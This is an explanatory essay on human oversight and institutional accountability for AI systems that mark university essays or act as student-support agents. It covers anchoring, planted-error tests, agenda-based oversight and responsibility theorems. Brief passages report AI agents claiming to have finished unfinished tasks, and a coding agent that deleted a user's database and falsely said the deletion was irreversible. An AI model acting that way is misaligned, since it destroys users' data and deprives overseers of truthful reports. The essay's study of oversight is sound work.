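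The lecturer could meet all these requirements and still miss the quotation penalty, because it shows up only across the cohort. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework by Gaube and colleagues, addresses this by dividing oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, someone corrects individual outputs, as the lecturer does. In the systemic layer, someone studies many outputs together and can recalibrate the system or change how people use it. In the compliance layer, someone enforces the law and the contract. People in one layer can alert those in another, so a lecturer who sees three odd marks could pass them to a colleague with the whole cohort's data.

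The framework also treats monitoring as dependent on whether the relevant information is available and whether the reviewer can detect and interpret it. In the essay case the information wasn't available to the lecturer, so training him to be more vigilant would have achieved little.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, writing down who did what exposed a risk of diffused responsibility between two official overseers, similar to that between the IT team and the lecturers. They tested whether the template was practical, but not whether people caught more errors after using it.

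### Five ways to combine a marker and a machine

Ofqual's January 2026 working paper compares five procedures for marking school and vocational exams. It says exam boards must make clear who is accountable for the final mark, but it doesn't specify who that is under each procedure. The last column of the table is therefore an inference from who makes the final decision.

| Procedure | Benefit | Failure it invites | Who holds the final mark |
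|---|---|---|---|
| AI marks everything and a person checks a sample | Saves the most time | Nobody sees errors outside the sample | The institution, for every script outside the sample |
| AI marks everything and a person reviews every mark | Someone could catch any error | Anchoring or uncritical approval | The reviewer |
| A person and AI mark separately, and large differences go to review | Avoids anchoring and checks the human marker | Errors that both make go unnoticed | The marker, or the reviewer if the marks differ |
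| AI marks most scripts and people mark flagged ones | Uses human time where AI is weakest | Students face different criteria, and the flags miss cases | The marker for flagged scripts, the institution for the rest |
| AI marks some assessment objectives and people mark others | Gives each the parts it does best | A student gets credit twice for one strength | Nobody, unless one person signs off the total |

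Sample checks are better for measuring errors than for protecting students from them. If 5 per cent of 1,000 essay marks are seriously wrong and someone carefully re-marks 50 of the essays, there is about an 8 per cent chance that the sample contains no errors. Even if the checker finds two or three errors, more than 40 students outside the sample still have a wrong mark. Ofqual asks whether people would have to re-mark every script if nobody could explain the error. If the cause was clear, they could re-mark only the affected scripts, but those students would in practice face slightly different criteria from everyone else.

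Flagging works only if the flags pick out the scripts that the AI marks badly. Before the update, nobody would have thought to flag long quotations. The system's confidence may not help much either, because it doesn't necessarily match its accuracy, as Ofqual notes. Sterz and colleagues describe a more careful version in which the machine proposes a set of answers that has a known probability of including the right one. If the set contains several answers, a person chooses among them. This has improved accuracy on some tasks, but the probability is based on earlier cases, so an update could make it wrong.

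Dividing the marking by objective might suit a history essay if the software marked referencing and the lecturer marked the argument. A well-chosen quotation could then earn credit under both headings. Someone would also need to be able to explain the total mark to the student.

The paper says that Ofqual's rules exclude AI as a "sole or primary marker", which seems to rule out sample checks and flagging for A-levels at present. Its discussion of AI as the main marker is hypothetical.

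It also claims that no current AI system exercises academic judgement, which it defines as deliberate thinking about what another person thinks. This was Ofqual's view in January 2026, and several of the marking studies it cites tested GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which newer models have long surpassed. More accurate marks wouldn't refute the claim, because it concerns how a marker arrives at a mark. But the claim would be a poor foundation for human review, because even if a later system did exercise academic judgement, the student would still need a person who could answer the appeal panel's questions.

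### What parallel marking costs

Parallel marking avoids anchoring because the lecturer never sees the AI's mark of 58. He reads the essay and gives it a 61, and the software then compares the two marks.

In the earlier invented example, marking 1,000 essays by hand takes 333 hours, whether or not an AI system also marks them. If the two marks differ enough on 150 essays to require another full reading, that adds 50 hours. The total of 383 hours is much less than the 667 hours two human markers would need before discussing any disagreements. Parallel marking therefore saves time as a form of second marking, but not compared with one lecturer working alone.

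What happens to the two marks also matters. One version that Ofqual describes averages them, which would give the student 59.5. She would miss the upper second with a mark that nobody had awarded or could give reasons for.

Anchoring can also recur during review. A second historian who sees both the 61 and the 58 may settle somewhere between them, so she should read the essay before seeing either mark. She also shouldn't treat the AI as just another colleague. Two historians usually disagree because of their individual quirks, according to guidance cited by Ofqual, whereas a human and an automated system may also differ systematically. Somebody should therefore look for patterns in the disagreements as well as resolve each one.

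### Judging before looking

A less demanding procedure lets the lecturer see the AI's mark only after he has recorded his own. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this order in two experiments. In the first, 150 people in Spain judged three defendants using witness statements and ratings of guilt that supposedly came from an AI system. The ratings fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. About half saw the rating before judging, and the rest judged first. Across the two experiments, wrong ratings reduced accuracy, particularly when participants saw them first.

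Agudo and colleagues also review earlier studies with similar findings. In one by Green and Chen, people predicting whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again were most accurate when they made one prediction before seeing the algorithm's and another afterwards. In another, by Buçinca and others, people estimating the carbohydrates in a meal were less influenced by wrong AI advice if they first committed to an answer, though it still had some effect. None of these tasks is much like marking an essay, and Agudo's participants were not professionals. Still, the finding recurs across quite different tasks and fits what is known about anchoring.

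Reviewers who judge first can still revise their judgement after seeing the AI's. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues judged first, yet on average they moved about halfway towards the AI's advice, whether it was better or worse than their own estimate. A lecturer who gave 61 and moved halfway towards the software's 58 would end up at 59.5, which software could produce by averaging the two marks. The first mark therefore needs to stand unless another reader changes it.

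Some evidence points the other way. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing court cases with AI advice caught most of its mistakes, and gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following its errors. However, they were checking separate legal requirements, and an essay mark is harder to divide this way.

### Finding out whether anyone is checking

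A department that lets reviewers see AI marks can plant some wrong ones and count how many the reviewers catch. Researchers tested the Greek teachers this way. A university could use old essays whose marks two historians had already agreed on, so that no current student risks receiving a false mark.

Suppose the department plants 20 wrong marks and its reviewers catch nine, or 45 per cent. That is just above the 40 per cent break-even point from the earlier example, but with so small a sample the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 26 to 66 per cent. Even if reviewers caught 45 of 100, the interval would still run from roughly 36 to 55 per cent. Three or four planted errors in one lecturer's batch would reveal almost nothing about that lecturer, so the department should use planted errors to judge the procedure, not to discipline staff.

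Planted errors may also be useful in training. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who see a system's mistakes during training can become better at spotting them later. The examples should include subtle faults as well as obvious ones, because a lecturer who notices a mark of 20 on a first-class essay may still miss a three-mark penalty for quotations.

Minimum review times have some support too. According to Sterz and colleagues, making people think about a case for a while before deciding seems to reduce anchoring somewhat, though people then like the system less. The pathologists in Rosbach's study also relied more on the AI when they were short of time. But software that blocks the "approve" button for eight minutes can't make anyone read the essay. The lecturer's workload has to include time for the review, so that it doesn't compete with 89 other essays.

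A form that requires written reasons only for changes to the AI's mark can discourage overrides, as Sterz and colleagues also warn. It seems better to ask lecturers for two or three sentences about every essay before the AI's mark and feedback appear. They then can't borrow the AI's reasons, and they have their own written assessment to show an appeal panel.

Logs are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Officials in Catalonia disagree with RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, only 3.2 per cent of the time, according to figures cited by Agudo and colleagues. Yet only 18 per cent of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. Such rare disagreement is a good reason to look more closely, although the ratings weren't necessarily wrong, because "high" may only mean higher than average. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*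 (2025) points out that a record of acceptances alone can't separate reliance on the AI from independent agreement. A log is therefore more useful if it includes the mark the lecturer gave before seeing the AI's output.

### When there are too many actions to review

All these procedures require a mark or score to review, but an AI agent may take dozens of small actions an hour. For example, a university might use one to support students who may drop out. The agent would read attendance records, write to students, book meetings with tutors and close cases when nobody replies. Having staff approve every email would defeat the purpose of using an agent, but a report at the end of term might come after a student has already left.

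Baum and colleagues propose "anticipatory oversight", which moves much of the human work to before and after the agent acts. The person in charge, called the principal, writes a "normative agenda" that sets out the agent's purpose, the limits on its authority, the considerations it should weigh and the triggers for escalation. For the student-support agent, the purpose might be to get struggling students to a tutor, and the limits might bar it from reading counselling notes. The considerations might include that a late reply isn't a refusal, and a trigger might require the agent to hand a case to a tutor as soon as a student mentions illness. The principal then inspects what the agent did, revises the agenda and repeats the process.

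Their own example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It declines a series of meetings, each for a sensible reason, but most of them were with students who asked at short notice. The leader discovers only from the pattern of refusals that she should have told the agent to protect time for supervision. The support agent could fail in the same way if it kept closing the cases of students who work long hours and answer late.

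If harm follows, the principal owes an explanation even if she was not at fault. Baum and colleagues call this strict moral answerability. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that nobody can answer for a harm they had no opportunity to respond to. Kiener replies that the principal had an earlier opportunity, when she could take precautions against harms of that type. This reply is persuasive if she wrote the agenda and had time to inspect the results, but much less so if her employer dictated the agenda and gave her ten minutes a week. Baum and colleagues accept that employers may constrain what she can write.

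They also separate the principal's failures from the provider's. The principal answers for an inadequate agenda or careless inspection, while the provider answers if the system can't turn the agenda into something the agent can follow, or if the agent doesn't follow it. Both may be fully answerable for the same harm, because one party's responsibility doesn't reduce the other's.

The proposal covers a single human principal, and its analysis of responsibility doesn't yet extend to institutions or to several people who share oversight. A university would therefore have to name someone, perhaps a senior tutor. If that person had to answer for the agent even when not at fault, they could easily be blamed for things they couldn't control. Baum and colleagues recognise that documented agendas and regular inspections can become "oversight theatre". They also cite tests in which agents reported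 finishing tasks that they hadn't finished, so an agent's own reports would be a poor basis for inspection. They think a high-risk agent that can't meet their requirements shouldn't be deployed until it can.

### The essay again

A department could combine the better-supported measures as follows.

1. Before marking begins, a named system owner tests the software on past essays, including pairs that differ only in how much they quote. The owner repeats the test after every update.
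2. The lecturer reads the student's essay without seeing an AI mark. He has twenty minutes, gives it a 61 and writes three sentences about her argument. The software locks his entry.
3. The AI system marks the essay separately and gives it a 58.
4. The software sends an essay to a second historian if the marks differ by more than five or fall on opposite sides of a class boundary. This essay goes to her because 61 and 58 fall on either side of 60.
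5. She reads it without seeing either mark and gives it a 62. She then reads the lecturer's reasons, sees both marks and sets the final mark at 61.
6. When marking is over, the system owner compares human and AI marks across the cohort and finds that the gap grows with the length of the quotations.

In step 5, the second historian can change the mark without anyone else's consent. If the lecturer also had to agree, the procedure could recreate the gap that Jiang and Naumov found in decisions needing two approvals. For essays that don't go to her, the lecturer's mark is final. In either case, the appeal panel can question one person who read the essay, formed a view before seeing the AI's mark and had the power to act on that view.

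Marking 90 essays this way takes the lecturer 30 hours, and sending 15 to a second reader would add five more. The three-minute checks took four and a half hours in total, so the department gets better marking but no longer saves time. It could recover some time by using the software to tidy up the lecturer's feedback once the marks are final.

A department that needs to save more time could give the lecturer ten minutes per essay. He would read it, record a degree class and one reason, and only then see the AI's mark. This would take 15 hours and bring back some anchoring. A second reading whenever the final mark fell outside his original class would catch a drift from 61 to 59, but not one from 66 to 62. The department would need to plant errors to find out how many other mistakes were missed.

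Even the full version leaves some students unprotected. If the lecturer and the AI system both give a high mark to a fluent essay with a thin argument, their marks will agree and nobody will look again. A random sample of second readings would show how often this happens, but it wouldn't correct most of the affected marks. A lecturer could also paste the essay into a chatbot and enter its mark as his own, and the close agreement might look reassuring.

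The procedure does not help a struggling student whom a dashboard rates as low risk, because there is no alert to review. Tutors would have to assess some low-risk students themselves, without seeing the rating, to learn how many struggling students the dashboard misses. Gaube and colleagues warn that relying on AI can also erode the expertise people need to oversee it. After a few years, a department that moved to the ten-minute version might have lecturers who had never marked a full batch unaided.

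If the department cuts the lecturer's twenty minutes to five, he can record beside each mark how long he had, but only someone with authority over his workload can restore the time.

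## How can the institution be made to answer for the system?

An appeal panel can ask the lecturer why he spent only five minutes on the essay, but the person who allowed him five minutes and the committee that chose the software may never have to appear. They decided whether and how the university would use the software, so it seems fairer to question them first and then ask what the lecturer did under the conditions they set.

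Green argues that when governments require human oversight, they move responsibility from agency leaders and vendors to frontline staff, who have little say over how a system works or why the agency wanted it. In Detroit, police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief blamed a "sloppy" investigation and said the technology hadn't failed, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective could have investigated more carefully, but the chief and the vendors were responsible for such a system being used at all.

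Institutions can also promote an algorithm's judgement, then play down its role when challenged. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity of an algorithm that helps to decide what support job seekers get, then reassured critics that it was only a "second opinion" for staff to review. A university could tell its finance committee that marking software is more consistent than lecturers, then tell an appeal panel that it only suggests marks. Green thinks even effective human review would draw attention away from the decision to adopt the system.

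### Proving that oversight works before relying on it

Under Green's proposal, an agency could not use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions until it had justified the choice in a written report and won public approval. The report would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision. Green would rule out some uses, such as predictive policing, however accurate the software became. For the rest, he weighs how much discretion the decision needs against how trustworthy the algorithm is.

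Marking a multiple-choice test takes little discretion, so reliable software could do it almost alone, and too much human involvement might make the marks worse. Marking an essay takes a good deal of discretion, so Green would leave it to people by default and allow software only if research showed that it improved their decisions. His high standard for trustworthiness includes openness about the source code and training data, so a university using a commercial language model could seldom meet it. On a strict reading, Green would therefore have people mark the history essays without AI.

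If the software passes, the agency must show that its staff can oversee it. Developers would first run quick experiments with members of the public, then test people who do the job. The agency would also need a plan for monitoring the system in use, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. Green wants regulators to assume that human oversight doesn't work until an agency produces evidence that it does. A history department could meet this requirement by planting wrong marks in a trial before it signs the contract. The trial would have to use the time limit the department intends to set, because results from lecturers who had twenty minutes per essay would reveal little about a three-minute check.

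The report then goes to the public or an elected body. One of Green's models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The nearest equivalent at a university is probably an academic board with elected staff and student members. Such a board is presumably a weaker check, since managers often write the papers it discusses.

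Green would still hold frontline staff accountable, but he says their accountability should be "tempered" according to whether the system was fit to use and whether anyone could reasonably have been expected to oversee it.

### Checking the people who check

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, agrees with Green that the remedy lies in institutional design, and also proposes checks on the overseers. The idea comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust a democracy because its institutions have distrust built into them. Elections and independent courts, for example, protect people who trusted the wrong official.

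Laux separates overseers who can shape the original decision, such as the lecturer, from those who can only correct it later, such as an appeal panel. Either kind may lack competence or have bad incentives, and he treats lack of time as an incentive problem.

He proposes six principles. Institutions should justify their oversight with evidence. They should be open about it, including whether the human involvement is real and how well overseers perform in tests. People affected need a way to appeal or go to court. No oversight body should have too much power. Auditors should serve for limited periods, so that they don't go easy on a client in the hope of more work. Some decisions should involve several people.

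These principles can conflict. An external examiner, who comes from another university to check standards, may reach the end of her term just as she has learned how the marking software fails. Adding people may also help less than expected. Laux notes that two people are almost always too few to improve a judgement by pooling their views, and that groups sometimes amplify their members' errors. He expects the principles to be more reliable against bad incentives than against incompetence. His argument rests on democratic theory, and he did not test it.

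The limit on power is probably the easiest for a university to apply. At Adelphi, the officer who issued the misconduct finding also rejected the appeal against it. To avoid the same problem, whoever runs a marking system should not decide appeals about it.

### What a university could set up

A university first needs to know which AI systems it has. Smith doubts that most universities could produce a single document listing every significant use of AI, and recommends a live inventory of what each system does and which group is responsible for it. Vendors add "smart" features through routine upgrades, so a one-time list would soon be out of date. *Student Protections Haven't Kept Up With Higher Ed's Adoption of AI* (Sanchez, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Student Defense looked at American colleges and concluded that protections for students lag behind the use of AI.

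For each system that affects students' results, the university could then make the following arrangements. They turn Green's and Laux's proposals into the kind of relationships Bovens described.

| Arrangement | Actor | Forum | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named system owner | A senior academic | Academic board | The board suspends the system or replaces the owner |
| Published decision criteria | The dean who approves them | Complaints panel | The panel sets aside a decision that ignored them |
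| Testing before adoption | The department that wants the system | Approval committee with student and outside members | Refusal, or a trial that doesn't affect marks |
| Vendor duties in the contract | The vendor | The university, then a court | Withheld payment, the bill for re-marking, or termination |
| Error records | The system owner | Examination board and external examiner | The board orders a re-mark of every affected essay |
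| Appeals | Whoever set the final mark, and the owner if the system is in question | An appeal officer with no part in the original decision | A new mark, and a check of the whole cohort |

The system's owner needs the authority to switch it off and to insist on enough marking time. Without that authority, the owner simply replaces more junior staff as the "moral crumple zone", the person blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

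Published criteria have to be specific enough to decide individual cases. Lander University, in South Carolina, says that AI may not be the "sole or determinative basis" for high-impact decisions such as admission. This is stricter than a ban on sole reliance, but a rejected applicant would still need a way to tell whether an AI score was determinative. One workable criterion is that admissions tutors must record their view of an application before seeing the score.

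The contract should require the vendor to announce updates in advance, keep the old version running until the university has tested the new one, and answer an appeal panel's questions. It should also state that human review doesn't release the vendor from these obligations.

Medsker and Virmani want logs that record what a system does as it acts, because an AI may give a false account afterwards. In 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a user's database and told him that the deletion couldn't be rolled back, but he then recovered the data himself. Medsker and Virmani also call for incident logs that the people affected can see. A university would have to remove other students' details, but it could still tell the history student that lecturers had reported a problem with long quotations. Lecturers will report more problems if reporting one doesn't automatically start an inquiry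 into the marks they signed.

An appeal officer who can change only one mark can't help the rest of the cohort. The officer should therefore have to pass any suspected fault to the system owner, who might then have ten days to check the other essays and report back.

### When an update needs fresh approval

A change to the vendor's software could invalidate all this testing. Poudyal, writing in Internet Policy Review in November 2026, imagines a university that approves an AI tool to help lecturers write feedback. A later update lets the tool propose and upload grades. The lecturer still clicks "Confirm", but the software now suggests both the grade and the reasons for it.

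Poudyal argues that a university's approval of an AI system for feedback doesn't cover its later use for grading. Feedback helps students learn, while a grade records what they have achieved and may decide whether they progress, so the university needs separate academic grounds for each use. A vendor's evidence that the new version performs better wouldn't provide those grounds.

Poudyal proposes requiring new approval when a tool moves from feedback to grading, when its role in misconduct decisions changes, or when a person becomes involved at a later stage than before. Academic officials with authority over assessment would decide whether the old approval still holds. Technical and procurement staff would supply most of the evidence, and students could point out harms the staff had missed. The EU's AI Act similarly requires vendors to have a high-risk system reassessed after a substantial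 modification. Poudyal thinks universities may need stricter criteria of their own, because what is acceptable depends on the course.

He has a good reason to include misconduct. In a study he cites, seven AI detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3 per cent of essays by non-native English writers. Those were older products, but a university that changed its detector or threshold without testing the change on its own students' writing would not know how many students it might falsely accuse.

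The update that produced the mark of 58 meets none of these three triggers. The software proposed marks both before and after the update, and the lecturer reviewed them at the same point. But Poudyal also says, more broadly, that universities should renew approval when an update materially changes a system's influence on assessment, and a three-mark penalty for quotations surely does. If the system owner tests every update, the university can reserve full academic approval for those that change the tool's role or the marks it proposes.

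Committees may struggle to keep up with changes to AI models. McIntosh, in *With AI models and use outpacing governance, committees need help*, describes how, over four days in June 2026, Anthropic released a model called Fable and then took it offline after the US government suspended foreign nationals' access. A university whose marking software ran on such a model might have had to accept a replacement within days. To help with this, the owner could suspend a system at once, but restarting it would require the academic officials to approve the new version. Lecturers would mark without it until then.

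### The airline that disowned its chatbot

A university might still try to blame the system for a mistake. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) discusses "moral outsourcing", in which organisations treat an AI system as an agent and deflect accountability onto it. Air Canada tried this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) by arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the argument. Jake Moffatt had booked a flight after a grandmother's death, relying on the chatbot's wrong advice that passengers could apply for a bereavement fare afterwards.

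According to Kirsten Thompson's *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (2024), the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and awarded $650.88 in damages.

The decision has little weight as precedent. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court, and Lerners' *It was my chatbot not me* explains that the tribunal hears only claims of up to $5,000. Medsker and Virmani add that Moffatt had a clear loss, a single cause and a forum able to hear the claim, which victims of more diffuse failures often lack. A student whose mark is three points too low may not know that anything went wrong. Still, a university that blamed its own software would be making much the same argument as Air Canada, and would probably lose too.

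### Objections to making the institution answer

A university could complete all the paperwork and change nothing. USU's *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, from an American university, lists approval, testing, vendor review, record-keeping and appeal protections among its aims, and a less diligent institution could copy the list without acting on it. Laux warns that written justifications can create an illusion of certainty about values. People may disagree about what makes a mark fair, even if they can agree on how to count deaths and injuries. The best defence is probably a measurable target with a consequence for missing it. For example, the department might commit to suspending the system if reviewers catch fewer than 60 per cent of planted errors.

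Managers may also use approval to avoid blame. After a bad year, the dean can say that the board approved the system, and board members can say that they relied on the dean's report. To prevent this, the approval record should name whoever vouched for each claim, so that the board can question that person later. Approval should also expire after a year or two, so that someone has to defend the system again in light of its error record.

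With more forums, a marking fault could come before an appeal officer, an examination board, the OIA and a data protection regulator, and each might assume that another was investigating. Laux wants some overlap between overseers so that they can check one another, but the student shouldn't have to work out which one to approach. She could make one complaint, and the university would have to pass it on and tell her who was dealing with it.

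Staff time is a more serious difficulty. If two historians each spent 20 minutes on 200 old essays to create a test set, that would take 133 hours, nearly half of the 283 hours that three-minute checks would save on 1,000 essays. The department could reuse the set after each update, so later tests would take much less time. Universities could also share the work. *Who should decide what AI does in the lecture hall?* (Bond and Sheba, 2026) suggests that sector bodies such as Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities, could support joint research and development so that smaller institutions help to shape AI tools. A shared test could establish whether the software penalises quotations, but each department would still have to find out whether its own lecturers notice. If a small department can't spare the time for that, it probably shouldn't let the software propose marks.

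Finally, lecturers may care less if the university answers for everything. Smith worries about a quiet "de-professionalisation", in which academics supervise automated marking instead of assessing work. This doesn't have to happen, because the university can answer for the software, the training and the time allowed, while the lecturer answers for reading the essay and for his reasons. Laux raises the possibility of holding negligent overseers liable, as doctors already can be. That would be fair to a lecturer only if the university had first given him the means to do the job.

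### Is accountability sometimes impossible?

Tibebu and Shemtaga raise a more radical problem in *The Accountability Horizon*, published in April 2026. They present a theorem that, under certain conditions, no way of dividing responsibility among individuals can meet four basic requirements:

- Only those whose actions affected the outcome may bear responsibility for it.
- Nobody's share may exceed the probability of the outcome, given their action and what they knew at the time.
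- At least one party must have more than a trivial share.
- The shares must add up to 100 per cent.

The theorem applies to loops, in which an AI system and a person influence each other within the same decision. It also assumes that the system's behaviour is a mixture of following human wishes and acting on its own policy, that the feedback settles into a stable result, and that anyone who can affect an outcome can foresee it to some degree.

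The system's autonomy is the product of two scores between 0 and 1. One measures how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let *a* be the lowest such product among the AI systems in the loop, and *n* the number of participants, human and artificial, in the smallest loop. The more autonomous the systems are, the less anyone can foresee, so no participant's share can exceed 1 − *a*. All the shares together then come to at most *n*(1 − *a*). They can't reach 100 per cent if

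*a* > 1 − 1/*n*

For one person and one AI system, the threshold is 0.5. For three participants it is about 0.67.

The history department's marking system doesn't meet the conditions. The software proposes a mark, the lecturer reviews it, and his response doesn't affect what the software does next. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that responsibility can always be allocated in one-way arrangements like this, however autonomous the AI is. But the arrangement is still one-way if the lecturer signs without reading, so being able to allocate responsibility doesn't guarantee that anyone can give the student reasons for the mark.

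If the software adapted to the lecturer's corrections as he worked through the batch, it would create a loop of two. With scores of 0.3 and 0.8, the product would be 0.24, well below the threshold. A student-support agent that writes to students, reads tutors' replies and changes its plans might score 0.9 and 0.8, for a product of 0.72. The shares could then total at most 2 × 0.28, or 56 per cent, leaving 44 per cent with nobody.

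These scores are invented, and measuring real ones would be difficult. Tibebu and Shemtaga checked the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems, which they say confirms that the model is consistent, but not that it describes real deployments. Universities may not be watching for such loops. *SUNY's AI policy has two strategic blind spots*, from On EdTech, criticises the State University of New York's policy for assuming that a person will always review what the AI proposes before anything happens.

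The requirements are also less basic than they look. If nobody's share of responsibility can exceed the probability of the outcome, a drunk driver with a 1 per cent chance of killing someone could bear at most 1 per cent of the responsibility for a death, which few people would accept. The proof also assumes that nobody outside the loop affects the outcomes, because outsiders don't change the rules by which the participants act. But outsiders can change the information those participants act on, and a university can switch the agent off. If the university counts as a cause, it can take on some or all of the missing 44 per cent.

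Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the result depends on dividing responsibility among individuals, and suggest holding groups responsible instead. They cite courts that hold several defendants jointly liable for harm that can't be divided. Answerability doesn't have to be divided into shares, so the tutor, the agent's owner and the vendor can each owe the student a full explanation.

They advise stopping AI systems from adapting to reviewers' responses while a decision is still under way. A history department can do this easily by freezing the marking software until the marks are final. But a support agent has to respond to tutors' replies to be of much use, so a university that wants one has to agree in advance to answer for what the agent does.
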